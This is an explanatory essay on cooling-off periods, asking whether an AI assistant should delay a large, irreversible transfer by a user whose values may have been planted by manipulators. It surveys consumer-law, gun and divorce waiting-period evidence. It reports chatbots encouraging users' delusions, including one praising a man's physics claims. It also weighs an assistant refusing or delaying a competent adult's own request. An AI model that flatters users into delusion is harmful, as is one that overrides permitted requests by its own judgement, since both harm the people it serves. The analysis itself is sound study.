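# Cooling-off periods and reversibility-weighted deference: delaying actions that follow from changed values

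## What is a delay on newly changed values supposed to protect against?

A cooling-off period is a fixed time in which a person can reconsider a decision before it becomes final. Consumer law gives one to people who buy from door-to-door salespeople. Several US states make gun buyers wait, and many governments require a wait before sterilisation, marriage or divorce. Reversibility-weighted deference applies the same idea to anyone who acts on another's instructions. They comply at once with decisions that are easy to undo, and ask for more time or more confirmation the harder a decision is to undo.

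Cooling-off periods most obviously protect against haste. A harder case is a person who is in no hurry and has the facts right, but whose values have changed because someone else worked to change them. A delay then postpones an action that follows from the person's current values, and whoever imposes it should explain why the person must wait to act on them.

Suppose a saver with £100,000 talks almost daily for several months with a persuasive group, or with a chatbot, and comes to care deeply about a cause that meant nothing to them before. The saver then asks an AI assistant with access to their bank account to send the cause the whole sum. The saver is calm and knows how much money it is, who will receive it and that it will not come back. When the assistant queries the request, the saver repeats it. A year earlier, the saver would have found the idea absurd.

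Parts of this story have already happened. The Human Line is a support group for people whose intense chatbot use ended in delusion or crisis, and for their families. It had around 200 members when Michigan Public (2026) described it, and the worst of their stories involve broken marriages, involuntary hospital stays and deaths. One member, Joe Alary of Toronto, lost tens of thousands of dollars, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). People join the group because something went wrong, so its size doesn't show how common the problem is.

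The payment itself is also close to current practice. In November 2026 the payments company TrueLayer announced that an AI agent had bought from a pizza chain by paying straight from a customer's bank account, the first such purchase in the UK. But four of the largest American banks let outside AI agents look at customers' accounts without letting them move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

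### Why obedience fails

The saver is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for. On one common understanding, an AI system is aligned with its principal when it tries to do what the principal wants. The saver's assistant may fully meet that standard, since it has understood the request and has no competing aims. But if a manipulator produced the saver's new values, making the assistant more loyal and skilled also makes it more useful to the manipulator.

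If an aligned AI takes its goals from whatever a person wants, an attacker can redirect the AI by changing what the person wants, without tampering with the AI or harming the person. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this weakness "persuasion as fragility" in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). A captured principal is one whose values someone has changed in this way, so that serving the principal now serves the manipulator.

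Christiano made the point in a larger argument about whether people with aligned AI could compete with AI systems pursuing their own goals. The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy too. Christiano applies this idea to the long-run future, assuming that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence that future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is roughly anything its holders can use for purposes they decide on later, such as money, computing power or political standing. On this view, people don't need to know today what they ultimately value, as long as they keep their resources and remain able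 to work out what to do with them.

Persuasion is one way the assumption can fail. A reader's comment on the post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, traces one source of the imbalance to the fact that only some values need living humans to decide what the resources are eventually for. An AI with a goal fixed in advance has nobody an opponent could usefully persuade, but an AI that serves the saver has to keep consulting the saver, so anyone who can persuade the saver can influence the AI's goals.

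The £100,000 is flexible influence on a small scale. While it sits in the account it can serve the saver's old values, the new ones, or whatever the saver comes to think in five years. After the transfer it serves one cause. Christiano had a related worry in the discussion under the post, where he was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". (Wei Dai, a critic in the same discussion, doubted that an AI could respect its user's mistakes and still do well by the user in the long run.)

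### Comply, warn, delay or refuse

The assistant has four broad options, and the risk in each depends on where the new values came from.

| Response | If the new values are the saver's own | If someone planted them |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | No risk: the saver does what they want with their own money | The manipulator gets £100,000 and the saver probably never recovers it |
| Warn, then comply | Some irritation | The saver has heard the objections before, perhaps from the manipulator, and has answers ready |
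| Delay | The cause gets its money late, and the saver may resent the suspicion | The saver has time to reconsider, and the manipulator has the same time to keep working |
| Refuse | The assistant overrules a competent adult | The money is safe for now, but the saver can find another way to send it |

The assistant's task is harder because it doesn't know which kind of preference change it is dealing with. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) offers one way to draw the line, based on people's preferences about what changes their preferences. Most people welcome self-development, a change they begin themselves by gathering knowledge or experience.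 Manipulation is a deliberate change by an outside party without the target's permission. On this account, it need not be secret, since a person can know exactly how the technique works and still be manipulated by it.

The saver's history fits both descriptions. The saver sought out the conversations, read a lot and learned things, but somebody at the other end may also have wanted the money from the start. Asking the saver is unlikely to settle the matter, because thorough manipulation also changes how its target sees the process. The saver may well describe those months as an awakening. With a chatbot, there may be no manipulator. CBS News reported in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that delusions can grow when a chatbot answers grandiose or paranoid ideas with encouragement. A definition that requires deliberate influence misses such a case, although the saver is no better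 off.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for AI systems that learn from people's shifting moral judgements. An AI should follow "legitimate" changes of preference and should perhaps ignore "illegitimate" ones, but to tell them apart it has to understand the mechanism behind the change. The saver's assistant may have seen only the final request. If the assistant is the chatbot that persuaded the saver, it has the whole record but is badly placed to judge it.

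This uncertainty is the main reason to use a delay. Refusing a transfer because the values behind it were planted requires deciding where those values came from. A delay doesn't require that decision if it is content-neutral, meaning that it is triggered by the size or finality of the transfer and not by disapproval of the cause.

### Waiting periods, rights of withdrawal and holds

Legislators and banks have built delays in several ways, and the saver would fare differently under each.

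A waiting period delays an action until a set time has passed. If the rule were thirty days, the assistant would keep the £100,000 in the account for thirty days, then send it if the saver still wanted it sent. During that time the saver is protected without having to do or doubt anything. The drawback is that everyone has to wait, including people whose minds nobody has tampered with.

Under a right of withdrawal, the deal goes through at once, and the person can cancel it for a limited time afterwards. The legal scholar Eidenmüller (2011) stresses that consumers may use such a right for any reason or none. Most examples concern purchases, but a Colorado rule on charitable pledges is close to the saver's case. According to Counsel Stack's *Colorado Statutes* (2026), a person who has pledged money to a charitable appeal can cancel until midnight of the third business day after receiving written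 confirmation. For gifts other than money, the limit is the first business day, and if a paid fundraiser knowingly broke the statute's rules, there is no time limit.

Such a right suits someone who regrets a decision the next morning. It would be much harder for the saver to use, because the saver would have only three business days to turn against convictions that took months to form. The right also depends on the recipient still having the money.

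A hold is a delay on one particular action because something about it raised suspicion. A bank might stop the saver's transfer because it empties the account and goes to a payee the saver has never paid before. Holds don't inconvenience the great majority of customers, but they single a person out, and the bank needs a reason to do that. The American banks' restriction on outside AI agents limits who may send the money, and waiting doesn't lift it, so it belongs to none of these types.

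### Impulse, error and changed values

Most people's intuition that waiting helps probably comes from cases where someone is angry or tempted. The saver's request is a value-driven action, one a person takes because of what they now care about, and the intuition may not apply to it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with a person's identity, and abstract values. Impulses belong to the first layer. Hunger and arousal make people more impatient and change how they judge risk, and people give disproportionate weight to whatever is immediately available. If the saver had reached for the phone in the middle of a rousing speech, a night's sleep might have been enough, because the state that produced the wish would have passed without anyone having to argue against it.

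A factual error is different because time alone does not correct it. If the saver wrongly believes that the cause is a registered charity, they may still believe it a month later. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to find out the truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a standard proposal for such cases in AI research, which is that the system should satisfy the preferences the person would have if they were better informed. The paper points out that this does not settle which preferences to satisfy, because even informed preferences can change through drift, choice or a more thorough transformation. If the saver already has the relevant facts, supplying more may change nothing.

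In one reported chatbot case, the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of new information. eNCA's *'I applied to be pope'*, an AFP report, describes a man who, with ChatGPT's help and praise, submitted dozens of papers on black holes and the Big Bang to scientific journals within weeks and spent his savings on purchases such as a $10,000 telescope. About a month after his wife left him, he read a news article about another Canadian and began to question what was happening. Because he had also lost his marriage and come across a story from outside the conversation, the case cannot show that waiting alone would have prompted his doubts. It is also closer to a case of error than to a pure change of values, since much of what went wrong was a belief about physics.

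When a change of values has settled, there may be no strong emotion to fade and no mistake to correct. Kanwal and Tran describe commitments and values as the layers that persist and guide behaviour across situations. After thirty days the saver may make the same request to the assistant, possibly more firmly if the group has phoned every evening.

Waiting still has some value. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain, and people who have already invested in a failing course tend to persist with it. A saver who has given away £100,000 has a strong motive to keep believing that the cause deserved it. Postponing the transfer at least keeps it from strengthening the saver's commitment to the cause, even if the wait doesn't weaken that commitment.

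### What the case for delay depends on

A rough calculation brings out the two things on which the case for delay rests. Let *p* be the chance that someone planted the saver's values, *r* the chance that a saver with planted values thinks better of the transfer during the wait, *L* the loss if the transfer goes ahead, and *c* the cost of waiting. On this narrow accounting a delay is worth imposing when

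*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10, *r* is 1 in 5 and *L* is £100,000. The expected saving is then £2,000, while a month's interest on the money at 4% a year is about £330, so the delay seems worthwhile. But these figures are invented, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. If *r* is zero, the delay protects nobody, however large the sum. *c* may also include more than interest, because a competent adult made to wait for their own money might have a complaint that £330 does not settle. *L* depends on which values are used to measure it, since the transfer is a £100,000 loss by the saver's old values but money well spent by their present ones.

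So the delay raises a factual question and an ethical one. The factual question is whether time undoes the change, either by itself or because of what people do with the time. The ethical question is whether making people wait when they haven't asked to wrongs them. That question would remain even if every planted value faded within the month, because savers who changed their minds freely would also have to wait.

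## How do cooling-off rights work in consumer law, and who uses them?

Shopping is the easiest place to study whether time undoes a change of mind. For about sixty years, legislators have let buyers cancel certain purchases, on the assumption that a sales pitch wears off once the salesperson has left and that buyers who no longer want the goods will then cancel. Most researchers who checked found very few cancellations. Perhaps the pitch hadn't worn off, or the buyers didn't know about the right, or they liked what they had bought. For the saver with £100,000, it matters which explanation is correct.

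### From hire purchase to the withdrawal button

The right of withdrawal entered British law with the Hire Purchase Act 1964. (Under hire purchase, a customer takes goods home, pays in instalments and owns them only after the last payment.) An official committee had suggested the right two years earlier. Its members found the idea of cancelling a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive", but they thought the buyers in question were usually credulous and the sellers unscrupulous (quoted in Sovern 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*).

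Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other states followed. In 1968 Congress gave borrowers three business days to cancel many loans secured on their homes. In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, issued a rule that lets buyers cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers within three days. The rule took effect in 1974 and remains in force.

Its supporters were concerned about selling in people's homes, where a buyer can't walk away as easily as in a shop and many people find it rude to ask a visitor to leave. Maryland's attorney general gave Congress one camera company's sales script, which began with a price of $9.97 a year. Later the salesperson was to ask whether the family could send the same sum every month instead, which would clear the debt in 15 months. A buyer who works out the total the next day may well want to cancel.

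Sovern found that American lawmakers debated the length of the cooling-off period with little evidence and settled on three days, which felt right.

The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most distance contracts, such as online orders, and from most contracts signed away from the trader's premises. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery. The right applies even if no one pressured the buyer. Online shoppers can't handle goods before paying, so the right also gives them a chance to inspect what they bought.

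Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to put a clearly labelled withdrawal function, or "withdrawal button", on their websites and apps. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes a two-step process meant to make leaving a contract as easy as entering it. Before the change, consumers often had to hunt for a form, draft an email or work through customer-support pages, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. The duty doesn't cover bespoke or perishable goods or certain hotel bookings, according to a summary for Irish businesses on Mondaq.

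The button may still not be legally required in every EU member state. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), dated 8 July, says national laws have put it into effect in all of them, but Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before the June deadline that Belgium had not yet passed its law.

Cooling-off rights can vary widely between products, as they did in the Australian state of Victoria. The table includes two of the rules that applied there in 2009, when the state's consumer regulator, Consumer Affairs Victoria, published its review *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*.

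| Law | What it covers | Time to cancel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Truth in Lending Act | Many loans and building contracts secured on the customer's home | Three business days | Excludes loans to buy or build the home |
| US FTC rule | Most sales in the buyer's home and at certain other locations | Three days | Ordinary shop sales fall outside it |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Most online and other distance sales, and sales away from the trader's premises | 14 days | Excludes bespoke and perishable goods, among others |
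| Victoria, doorstep sales (2009) | Purchases over A$50 | Ten days | Rises to six months if the seller hides the right |
| Victoria, used cars (2009) | Cars from licensed dealers | Three business days | The dealer may keep A$100 or 1% of the price, whichever is greater, and the buyer can waive the right |

The waiver in the last row caused problems. Some dealers used one in 30 to 40 per cent of sales, usually producing the form when the buyer came to collect the car. The buyer wanted to drive it home, and signed. For houses and building contracts, Victoria made buyers take legal advice before giving up the right. This is safer, but the advice would cost too much for small purchases.

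### How many buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that probably had to offer a right of withdrawal. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, 175 of them home-improvement contractors and 25 of them gyms. Of the 200, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right, and together those 155 had handed out at least 162,546 notices.

Of these 155 sellers, 35% said buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% cancelled. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. By comparison, American shoppers returned almost 9% of retail purchases by value in 2012, although that figure includes unwanted gifts and some fraud.

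Earlier surveys had found much the same. In 1981 the FTC commissioned a survey of more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had recently bought from a direct seller had used the agency's cooling-off rule to cancel. In a companion survey, direct-selling companies reported that customers canceled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Sovern compared sellers who only handed over the written notice of the right to cancel with sellers who also talked about it. Of the 51 who never mentioned the right, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of the 106 who mentioned it. The difference is statistically significant, and Sovern recommends that lawmakers require spoken notice as well as written.

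The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the sellers chose whether to mention the right to cancel. One contractor brought it up when a customer was "hemming and hawing", so some of the customers who heard about it were already doubtful. Another avoided the subject for fear of prompting a cancellation.

One of the results also depends on how Sovern coded vague answers. Eleven sellers, all of whom mentioned the right, gave answers such as "very few", and Sovern counted them as having cancellation rates of 1% to 5%. With this coding, about 43% of the sellers who mentioned the right had rates of at least 1%, against 20% of those who didn't. Moving the eleven into the lowest group would lower the 43% to about 33%, still above the 20%. The 53% and 27% don't depend on this choice.

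A bigger problem is that nearly nine in ten businesses declined to take part, and a company that relies on hard selling has little reason to discuss its cancellations with a stranger. Sovern also couldn't survey pure door-to-door sellers, the original target of these laws, because so few remain. Fourteen respondents volunteered that other firms used high-pressure methods or that customers had complained about them.

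People in Victoria appear to use the right much more often. Researchers for Consumer Affairs Victoria interviewed 1,500 adults by telephone in 2008, and 8% had used a legal right of withdrawal in the previous two years. Another 11% thought they had, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the law covered their purchase. About 43% of adults had signed a contract that carried the right, so nearly one in five of those who could have cancelled did so at least once.

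This is consistent with Sovern's figures, which come from sellers and are shares of contracts. The Victorian figure counts people over two years, and one person may sign several contracts. The products also differ. In Victoria, 59% of those who cancelled were leaving a gas or electricity contract, and four-fifths had bought over the phone or at the door. One of them, Mandy, signed with a new energy company at the door, then rang her old supplier, which beat the offer, so she cancelled at no cost. A homeowner who has spent weeks choosing a contractor for a new kitchen has much less reason to cancel.

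### Why most people don't use the right

Supporters of these laws can treat low use as a sign of success. If customers can cancel, a salesperson gains little by pressuring them, so hard selling should disappear and leave few sales to cancel. Officials in several American states told the FTC that complaints had fallen sharply after their laws took effect. But the Michigan Consumer Council, whose state already had such a law, still heard from 68 unhappy doorstep customers, only seven of whom had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Sovern doubts that such rare cancellations would deter a dishonest seller.

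Sellers react when cancellations become common. One telecommunications company in Victoria found that a fifth of its customers were cancelling while its sales teams used the right to cancel as a selling point, telling people they could sign now and think later. After the company retrained its staff, the rate fell to 5%. A company selling "wealth education" avoided the problem by selling at seminars, which the law mostly didn't cover. Its representative recalled that once, when the company promoted a cooling-off period, about 70% of buyers applied for a refund. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that some of the hardest selling happens where buyers have no right to cancel.

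Ignorance explains part of the low use. A third of Victorian buyers didn't know about the right when they made their purchase, and Sovern's comparison supports the same conclusion. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because nobody in the 1981 consumer survey had used the three-day right, even though 43% of respondents mentioned it without prompting and another 41% said they knew of it when asked.

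Even buyers who know about the right may not use it. People grow attached to what they own, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a candy bar at random, and about nine in ten refused to swap. People also tend to discount evidence that they chose badly and to overestimate, when they buy, how likely they are to cancel later. A right of withdrawal can therefore help a seller make a sale that the buyer never gets round to cancelling. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the sellers who answered the question thought that the right made customers more willing to buy.

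Buyers may remember their right to cancel but find using it too unpleasant. After hours of sales pressure, a couple in Victoria, Australia, spent just over A$6,000 on an educational programme for their children, then argued about cancelling until the period ran out. The wife, Lisa, told the researchers that she had felt too embarrassed to admit the mistake and dreaded another confrontation with the salesman. The cooling-off period gave her time to reconsider, but she still had to act to cancel. A withdrawal button would at least have spared her the conversation. If effort and awkwardness stop people from cancelling, cancellations in the EU should rise now that traders must provide one.

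Sellers can also use the cooling-off period. An introduction agency, which matches single people for a fee, told the Victorian researchers that about three clients a month initially changed their minds. Staff then rang them to "address their concerns", and only one in three cancelled.

The remaining explanation is that most buyers are content. In the 1981 survey, 78% were very satisfied with their purchase, and of the few who were less satisfied and did nothing, 63% said they weren't all that dissatisfied. But about 82% of buyers in that survey received the goods only after the three days had passed, so they could not have been disappointed with the goods before then. In Victoria, 24% of buyers had second thoughts at some point, as did 49% of those who bought by telephone. When researchers asked dissatisfied buyers why they hadn't cancelled, the most common answer, given by 23%, was that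 the period had already ended.

Late regret is the explanation most relevant to the saver. Another Victorian, Louise, paid about A$8,000 for an education package after a salesman told her that her children were behind at school. She still believed him when the ten-day cooling-off period ended, although the pressure of the evening had passed by then, and months later she still felt that she had failed her children. They lost interest in the package long after the ten days were over. Louise told the researchers that the right to cancel probably wouldn't have helped, because she and her husband had bought the package believing it would work.

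### Waiting first or undoing later

Inertia makes the right of withdrawal weak because buyers must act to cancel. If buyers instead had to confirm a purchase after a waiting period, inertia would protect them, because those who did nothing would keep their money.

Congress and the FTC each considered both delaying a deal and letting the consumer cancel it afterwards. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower could pledge a home as security. The committee that reconciled the bill with the Senate's version changed this to a right to cancel in the three days afterwards, and gave no reason. At the FTC's hearings in 1971, a New York consumer group backed a proposal under which a doorstep sale would take effect only if the buyer later sent in an approval, but the FTC chose a right to cancel.

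In Victoria, retirement village residents had to have the contract documents for at least 21 days before signing, and could cancel for three days afterwards. The operators whom researchers interviewed had never seen anyone cancel during those three days. Volume builders similarly reported that 12 to 15 weeks passed between the first consultation and the contract, and that 20 to 25 per cent of customers dropped out during that time. They said the five-day right to cancel after signing was largely irrelevant.

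So people do withdraw when they have time before committing. But a family planning a house spends those weeks getting quotes, soil tests and drawings, and may drop out because of what it learns. The figures can't separate the effect of information from the effect of time. An advantage of a right of withdrawal is that the buyer can sometimes try the product before deciding. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while learning more "option value".

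### Projection bias and the seller's price

To compare the two designs, it helps to be precise about the mistake they are meant to correct. Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. A hungry shopper buys too much food, and someone fired up on New Year's Day pays for a year at the gym. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave the idea a formal definition in 2003:

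predicted value = *α* × value in today's state + (1 − *α*) × true value in the future state.

The number *α* measures the bias. When *α* is 0, a person predicts correctly, and when it is 1, they assume they will always feel as they do today.

Michel and Stenzel (2018), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, build this formula into a model of a market with one seller. They cite evidence that the bias affects real purchases, including studies linking catalogue orders for clothes and sales of convertibles to changes in the weather. In their model, customers are either motivated or unmotivated, and this can change between buying a product and using it. The seller knows about the bias and sets the price to exploit it.

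Suppose that a product is worth 10 to a motivated customer and 2 to an unmotivated one. Whatever customers feel today, they are equally likely to be motivated or unmotivated when they use the product, so it is worth 6 on average. If *α* is one half, a motivated customer imagines that the product would still be worth 6 on an unmotivated day, and so expects an average value of 8. An unmotivated customer makes the reverse mistake and expects only 4.

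Suppose also that each unit costs the seller 2.50 to make, and that half of all customers are motivated on the day of the sale. At a price of 4, everybody buys, and the seller earns 1.50 per potential customer. At a price of 8, only the motivated half buys, but the seller earns 5.50 per sale, or 2.75 per potential customer, so the seller charges 8. Those who buy pay 8 for something worth 6 on average, a loss of 2 each, or 1 per potential customer.

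With a waiting period, customers sign a letter of intent and must confirm it one period later, before the product arrives. At a price of 8, only the quarter of customers who are motivated on both occasions buy, so the seller's profit falls to about 1.38. Charging 4 still earns 1.50, because everybody signs and confirms. The seller therefore cuts the price to 4, and customers gain 2 on average.

A right of withdrawal works differently because customers decide whether to keep the product after it arrives, when they know how they feel. If returns are free, the seller's best price is 10. Motivated customers order the product, and those who are still motivated when it arrives keep it. They pay what it is worth to them, so no customer gains or loses.

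The ranking depends on what the product costs to make. The table gives the price under each policy and the average gain or loss per potential customer, excluding any cost of the delay.

| Cost per unit | No policy | Waiting period | Right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price 8, loss of 1 | Price 4, gain of 2 | Price 6, gain of 2 |
| 2.50 | Price 8, loss of 1 | Price 4, gain of 2 | Price 10, no gain or loss |
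| 5 | Price 8, loss of 1 | Price 8, loss of 0.50 | Price 10, no gain or loss |

A seller whose cost is 5 can't afford to charge 4, so it keeps the price at 8 even with a waiting period. Fewer people buy, but those who confirm still overpay. The right of withdrawal is better in that case because it stops the loss altogether.

Sometimes neither policy helps. If *α* is only a quarter and the product costs 1 to make, the seller already does best by charging 5 and selling to everybody, which leaves customers with an average gain of 1. A waiting period only delays that gain. With a right of withdrawal, the seller raises the price to 8 and half the customers return the product. Those who keep it gain 2 each, so the average gain is still 1. Michel and Stenzel therefore conclude that neither policy is always better than the other, or even than having no policy.

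The example also shows that a low cancellation rate doesn't by itself mean a policy has failed. When the waiting period helps customers most, they all confirm their purchases, and they gain from the lower price the seller offers because they could have backed out. Sovern's doubts about deterrence therefore need support from other data. In the published version of the paper, Michel and Stenzel (2021) show that sales volumes before and after the change are enough to judge a waiting period. Judging a right of withdrawal also requires return rates and the size of the market, so surveys of cancellations alone aren't enough for either.

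The model assumes a single seller, so it fits a salesperson in the customer's living room better than an online marketplace. More important for the saver, it also assumes that a customer's motivation on the second occasion doesn't depend on their motivation on the first. Michel and Stenzel say that linking the two would change the numbers but not the general findings. But at the extreme, where a motivated customer always stays motivated, everyone who signs the letter of intent also confirms it, so the second decision filters out nobody. Consumer Affairs Victoria likewise considers cooling-off periods best suited to purchases that people quickly change their minds about, and the saver is unlikely to have a quick change of mind.

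### Helping the hasty at little cost to others

Economists often defend cooling-off periods by comparing how much they help people who make mistakes with how much they burden everybody else. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue, Rabin, Colin Camerer and Samuel Issacharoff called this approach "asymmetric paternalism". A policy qualifies if it greatly helps people who err and does little or no harm to people who don't. In a 1999 passage that Consumer Affairs Victoria quotes, Camerer had similarly argued that a careful buyer loses only "an unnecessary three-day wait", so even conservatives who dislike state intervention should find the policy appealing.

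The costs to business seem small. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right had cost them nothing or very little. But hardly anyone uses the right, which may explain both why it costs sellers so little and why it does little good. Sovern also warns that lawmakers may believe the right has solved the problem and stop looking for a better remedy.

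Delay is a greater burden when people urgently want what they are waiting for. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 (RESPA) originally made American home buyers wait at least twelve days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Some waited much longer, and buyers anxious to move in were furious. A crowd mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game, chanting "down with RESPA", and Congress later amended the law.

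Asymmetric paternalism also depends on being able to identify who has made a mistake. Impulse buyers who regret a purchase a few days later have judged it a mistake themselves. The saver may have no regrets by then, and would see the wait as a burden on someone who had made no mistake.

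## Do statutory waiting periods change minds, and what do they cost?

Consumer law mostly lets people cancel after they buy, but legislators in various places make people wait before they can act on some weightier decisions, such as collecting a gun, ending a marriage, having an abortion or obtaining drugs to end their life. People who don't come back after the wait don't get what they asked for.

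A fall in numbers after a waiting period is introduced does not by itself show that people changed their minds, though supporters tend to treat it as proof. Suppose 100 couples apply for a divorce and only 80 are divorced a year later. Some of the other 20 have reconciled. Some still want to part but missed the second appointment because neither spouse could get the day off. Others have started a court case or will apply again next spring. Only the couples who reconciled have changed their minds, but the divorce statistics do not separate them from the rest of the 20.

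### Buying a gun

The case for making gun buyers wait is mostly that anger and despair can push people towards violence but usually pass. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) cites research showing that domestic violence rises by 10% when the local football team loses unexpectedly. If an angry buyer has to wait a few days for a handgun, they may calm down before they can collect it.

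Luca and colleagues recorded every change in state handgun waiting laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. Counting Washington, D.C., 44 states had a wait at some point, typically of two to seven days. In simplified form, their model is

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + *β* × wait + *γ* × background check + other factors.

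The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for national swings in violence. The other factors include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and age. After adjusting for all of these, *β* measures how the death rate changed when a waiting period took effect. For gun homicides *β* is −0.186, and e^−0.186 is about 0.83, so a waiting period is associated with roughly 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer deaths a year in an average state.

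Such comparisons are risky because states choose their own laws, and a state might adopt a waiting period just as violence is falling for some other reason. The researchers avoided this problem by using the Brady Act, a federal law. From February 1994, it required background checks on handguns sold by licensed dealers and a five-day wait while the police ran the checks. Nineteen states acquired a waiting period only because of the Act. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when an instant check replaced it. The table gives the main estimates, converted to percentages.

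| Estimate from Luca and colleagues | Gun homicides | Gun suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2014 | 17% lower | 7% lower | No clear change |
| 1977–2014, allowing each state its own trend | 12% lower | No clear change | 5% higher (weak evidence) |
| Brady Act years, 1990–1998 | 17% lower | 6% lower | No clear change |

The homicide result is more robust than the suicide result. When the model includes a separate long-run trend for each state, the fall in gun suicides nearly disappears, and suicides by other means appear to rise.

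The Brady Act result has a weakness too, because the Act brought background checks and waits to many of the same states at the same time. When the model includes only the wait, the estimated reduction in gun homicides is about 10% and too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate rises to 17% when the model also includes background checks, which it can separate from waits only because some states, such as Colorado, got the checks without the wait. The result also depends on which states are counted as having had a wait. Luca and colleagues classify 16 states differently from Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, whose 2000 study of the Brady Act found no clear effect on homicide.

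*Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The economists Griffin Edwards, Erik Nesson and Joshua Robinson and the law professor Fredrick Vars studied handgun purchase delays from 1990 to 2013, including delays caused by licensing. They found 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides where buyers had to wait, no significant rise in other suicides, and no significant change in homicides. Both teams' main estimates show fewer gun suicides, but each team's strongest result is weak or absent in the other's study. The two studies use similar methods, which suggests that the results depend on the years covered and how state laws are coded. In its 2020 review, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grades studies of gun policy, rated the evidence that waits reduce gun suicides as "moderate", one step below its top grade.

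If waiting periods do prevent deaths, they can't do it just by postponing harm. If every dangerous buyer did the same harm a week later, one week's deaths would move from the first year into the next. The first year's total would fall by at most a fifty-second, or about 2%, and later totals would return to normal. Luca and colleagues find that gun homicides are still about 17% lower four or more years after a state adopts a waiting period. They find no significant change in homicides by other means.

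It is much harder to tell people who calmed down from people who gave up. Searchlight New Mexico's *Judge strikes down New Mexico's seven-day gun sale waiting period* quotes Erik Rasmussen, an Albuquerque gun shop owner, who says that customers from other states won't make a second trip and that the wait discourages local buyers. Rasmussen has a commercial interest, but his complaint is plausible, and nothing suggests that these customers had been in a rage. Some people with violent plans may also have given up because a second trip was too much trouble.

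The distinction hardly matters for public safety, because a death prevented by inconvenience counts just as much, but it matters a good deal for the saver with £100,000. The gun studies support delay both as a remedy for short-lived states of mind and as an obstacle. They contain no evidence about people who want something because their values have changed.

### Ending a marriage

Few couples apply for divorce on impulse, so divorce is closer to the saver's case. South Korea used to let couples who agreed to divorce finish the process very quickly. Family courts began experimenting with short waits in 2005, and since June 2008 the law has required couples to wait one month, or three if they have young children. In *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce*, Jungmin Lee (2013) used the fact that courts introduced waits at different times to study their effect, and found that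 they reduced divorce.

This is better evidence than a national before-and-after comparison, but it still doesn't separate couples who reconciled from couples who didn't finish the divorce. A Korean couple has to appear before a judge after the wait, so couples who let the process lapse or argue about the date also stay married. Judges can shorten or waive the period where waiting would cause unbearable hardship, for example because of violence.

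China introduced a 30-day wait on 1 January 2021 for couples who agree to divorce and register it at a civil affairs office. During the 30 days, either spouse can withdraw the application alone. Both must then return to the office together within a further 30 days, or the application lapses. Couples who divorce in court don't face this wait. The Ministry of Civil Affairs publishes figures for both kinds of divorce.

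| Year | Registered divorces (millions) | Court divorces (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 4.70 |
| 2020 | 3.74 | 0.60 | 4.34 |
| 2021 | 2.14 | 0.70 | 2.84 |
| 2022 | 2.10 | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| 2023 | 2.59 | 1.01 | 3.61 |

Registered divorces fell by 43% in the first year, but this overstates the rule's effect for at least two reasons. First, many couples hurried to divorce before the rule began. Over a million registered in the last quarter of 2020, against fewer than 300,000 in the first quarter of 2021, when nobody who applied in January could finish before the end of the month. Second, some couples went to court instead. Court divorces rose by about two-thirds, from 0.60 million in 2020 to 1.01 million in 2023, although it isn't clear from these figures how many of those couples would otherwise have registered.

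By 2023, divorces had partly recovered, from 35% below the 2020 level to 17% below it. Pandemic closures probably pushed some divorces from 2022 into 2023, and China also had fewer new marriages that could end in divorce, so the waiting period doesn't explain all of the remaining 17% drop.

The Chinese rule also gives each spouse a veto. If one has second thoughts or doesn't turn up, the application fails, even though the other hasn't changed their mind about leaving. Critics worried most about abused spouses, who can then divorce only by suing, and Chinese courts often refuse a first petition.

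### Having an abortion

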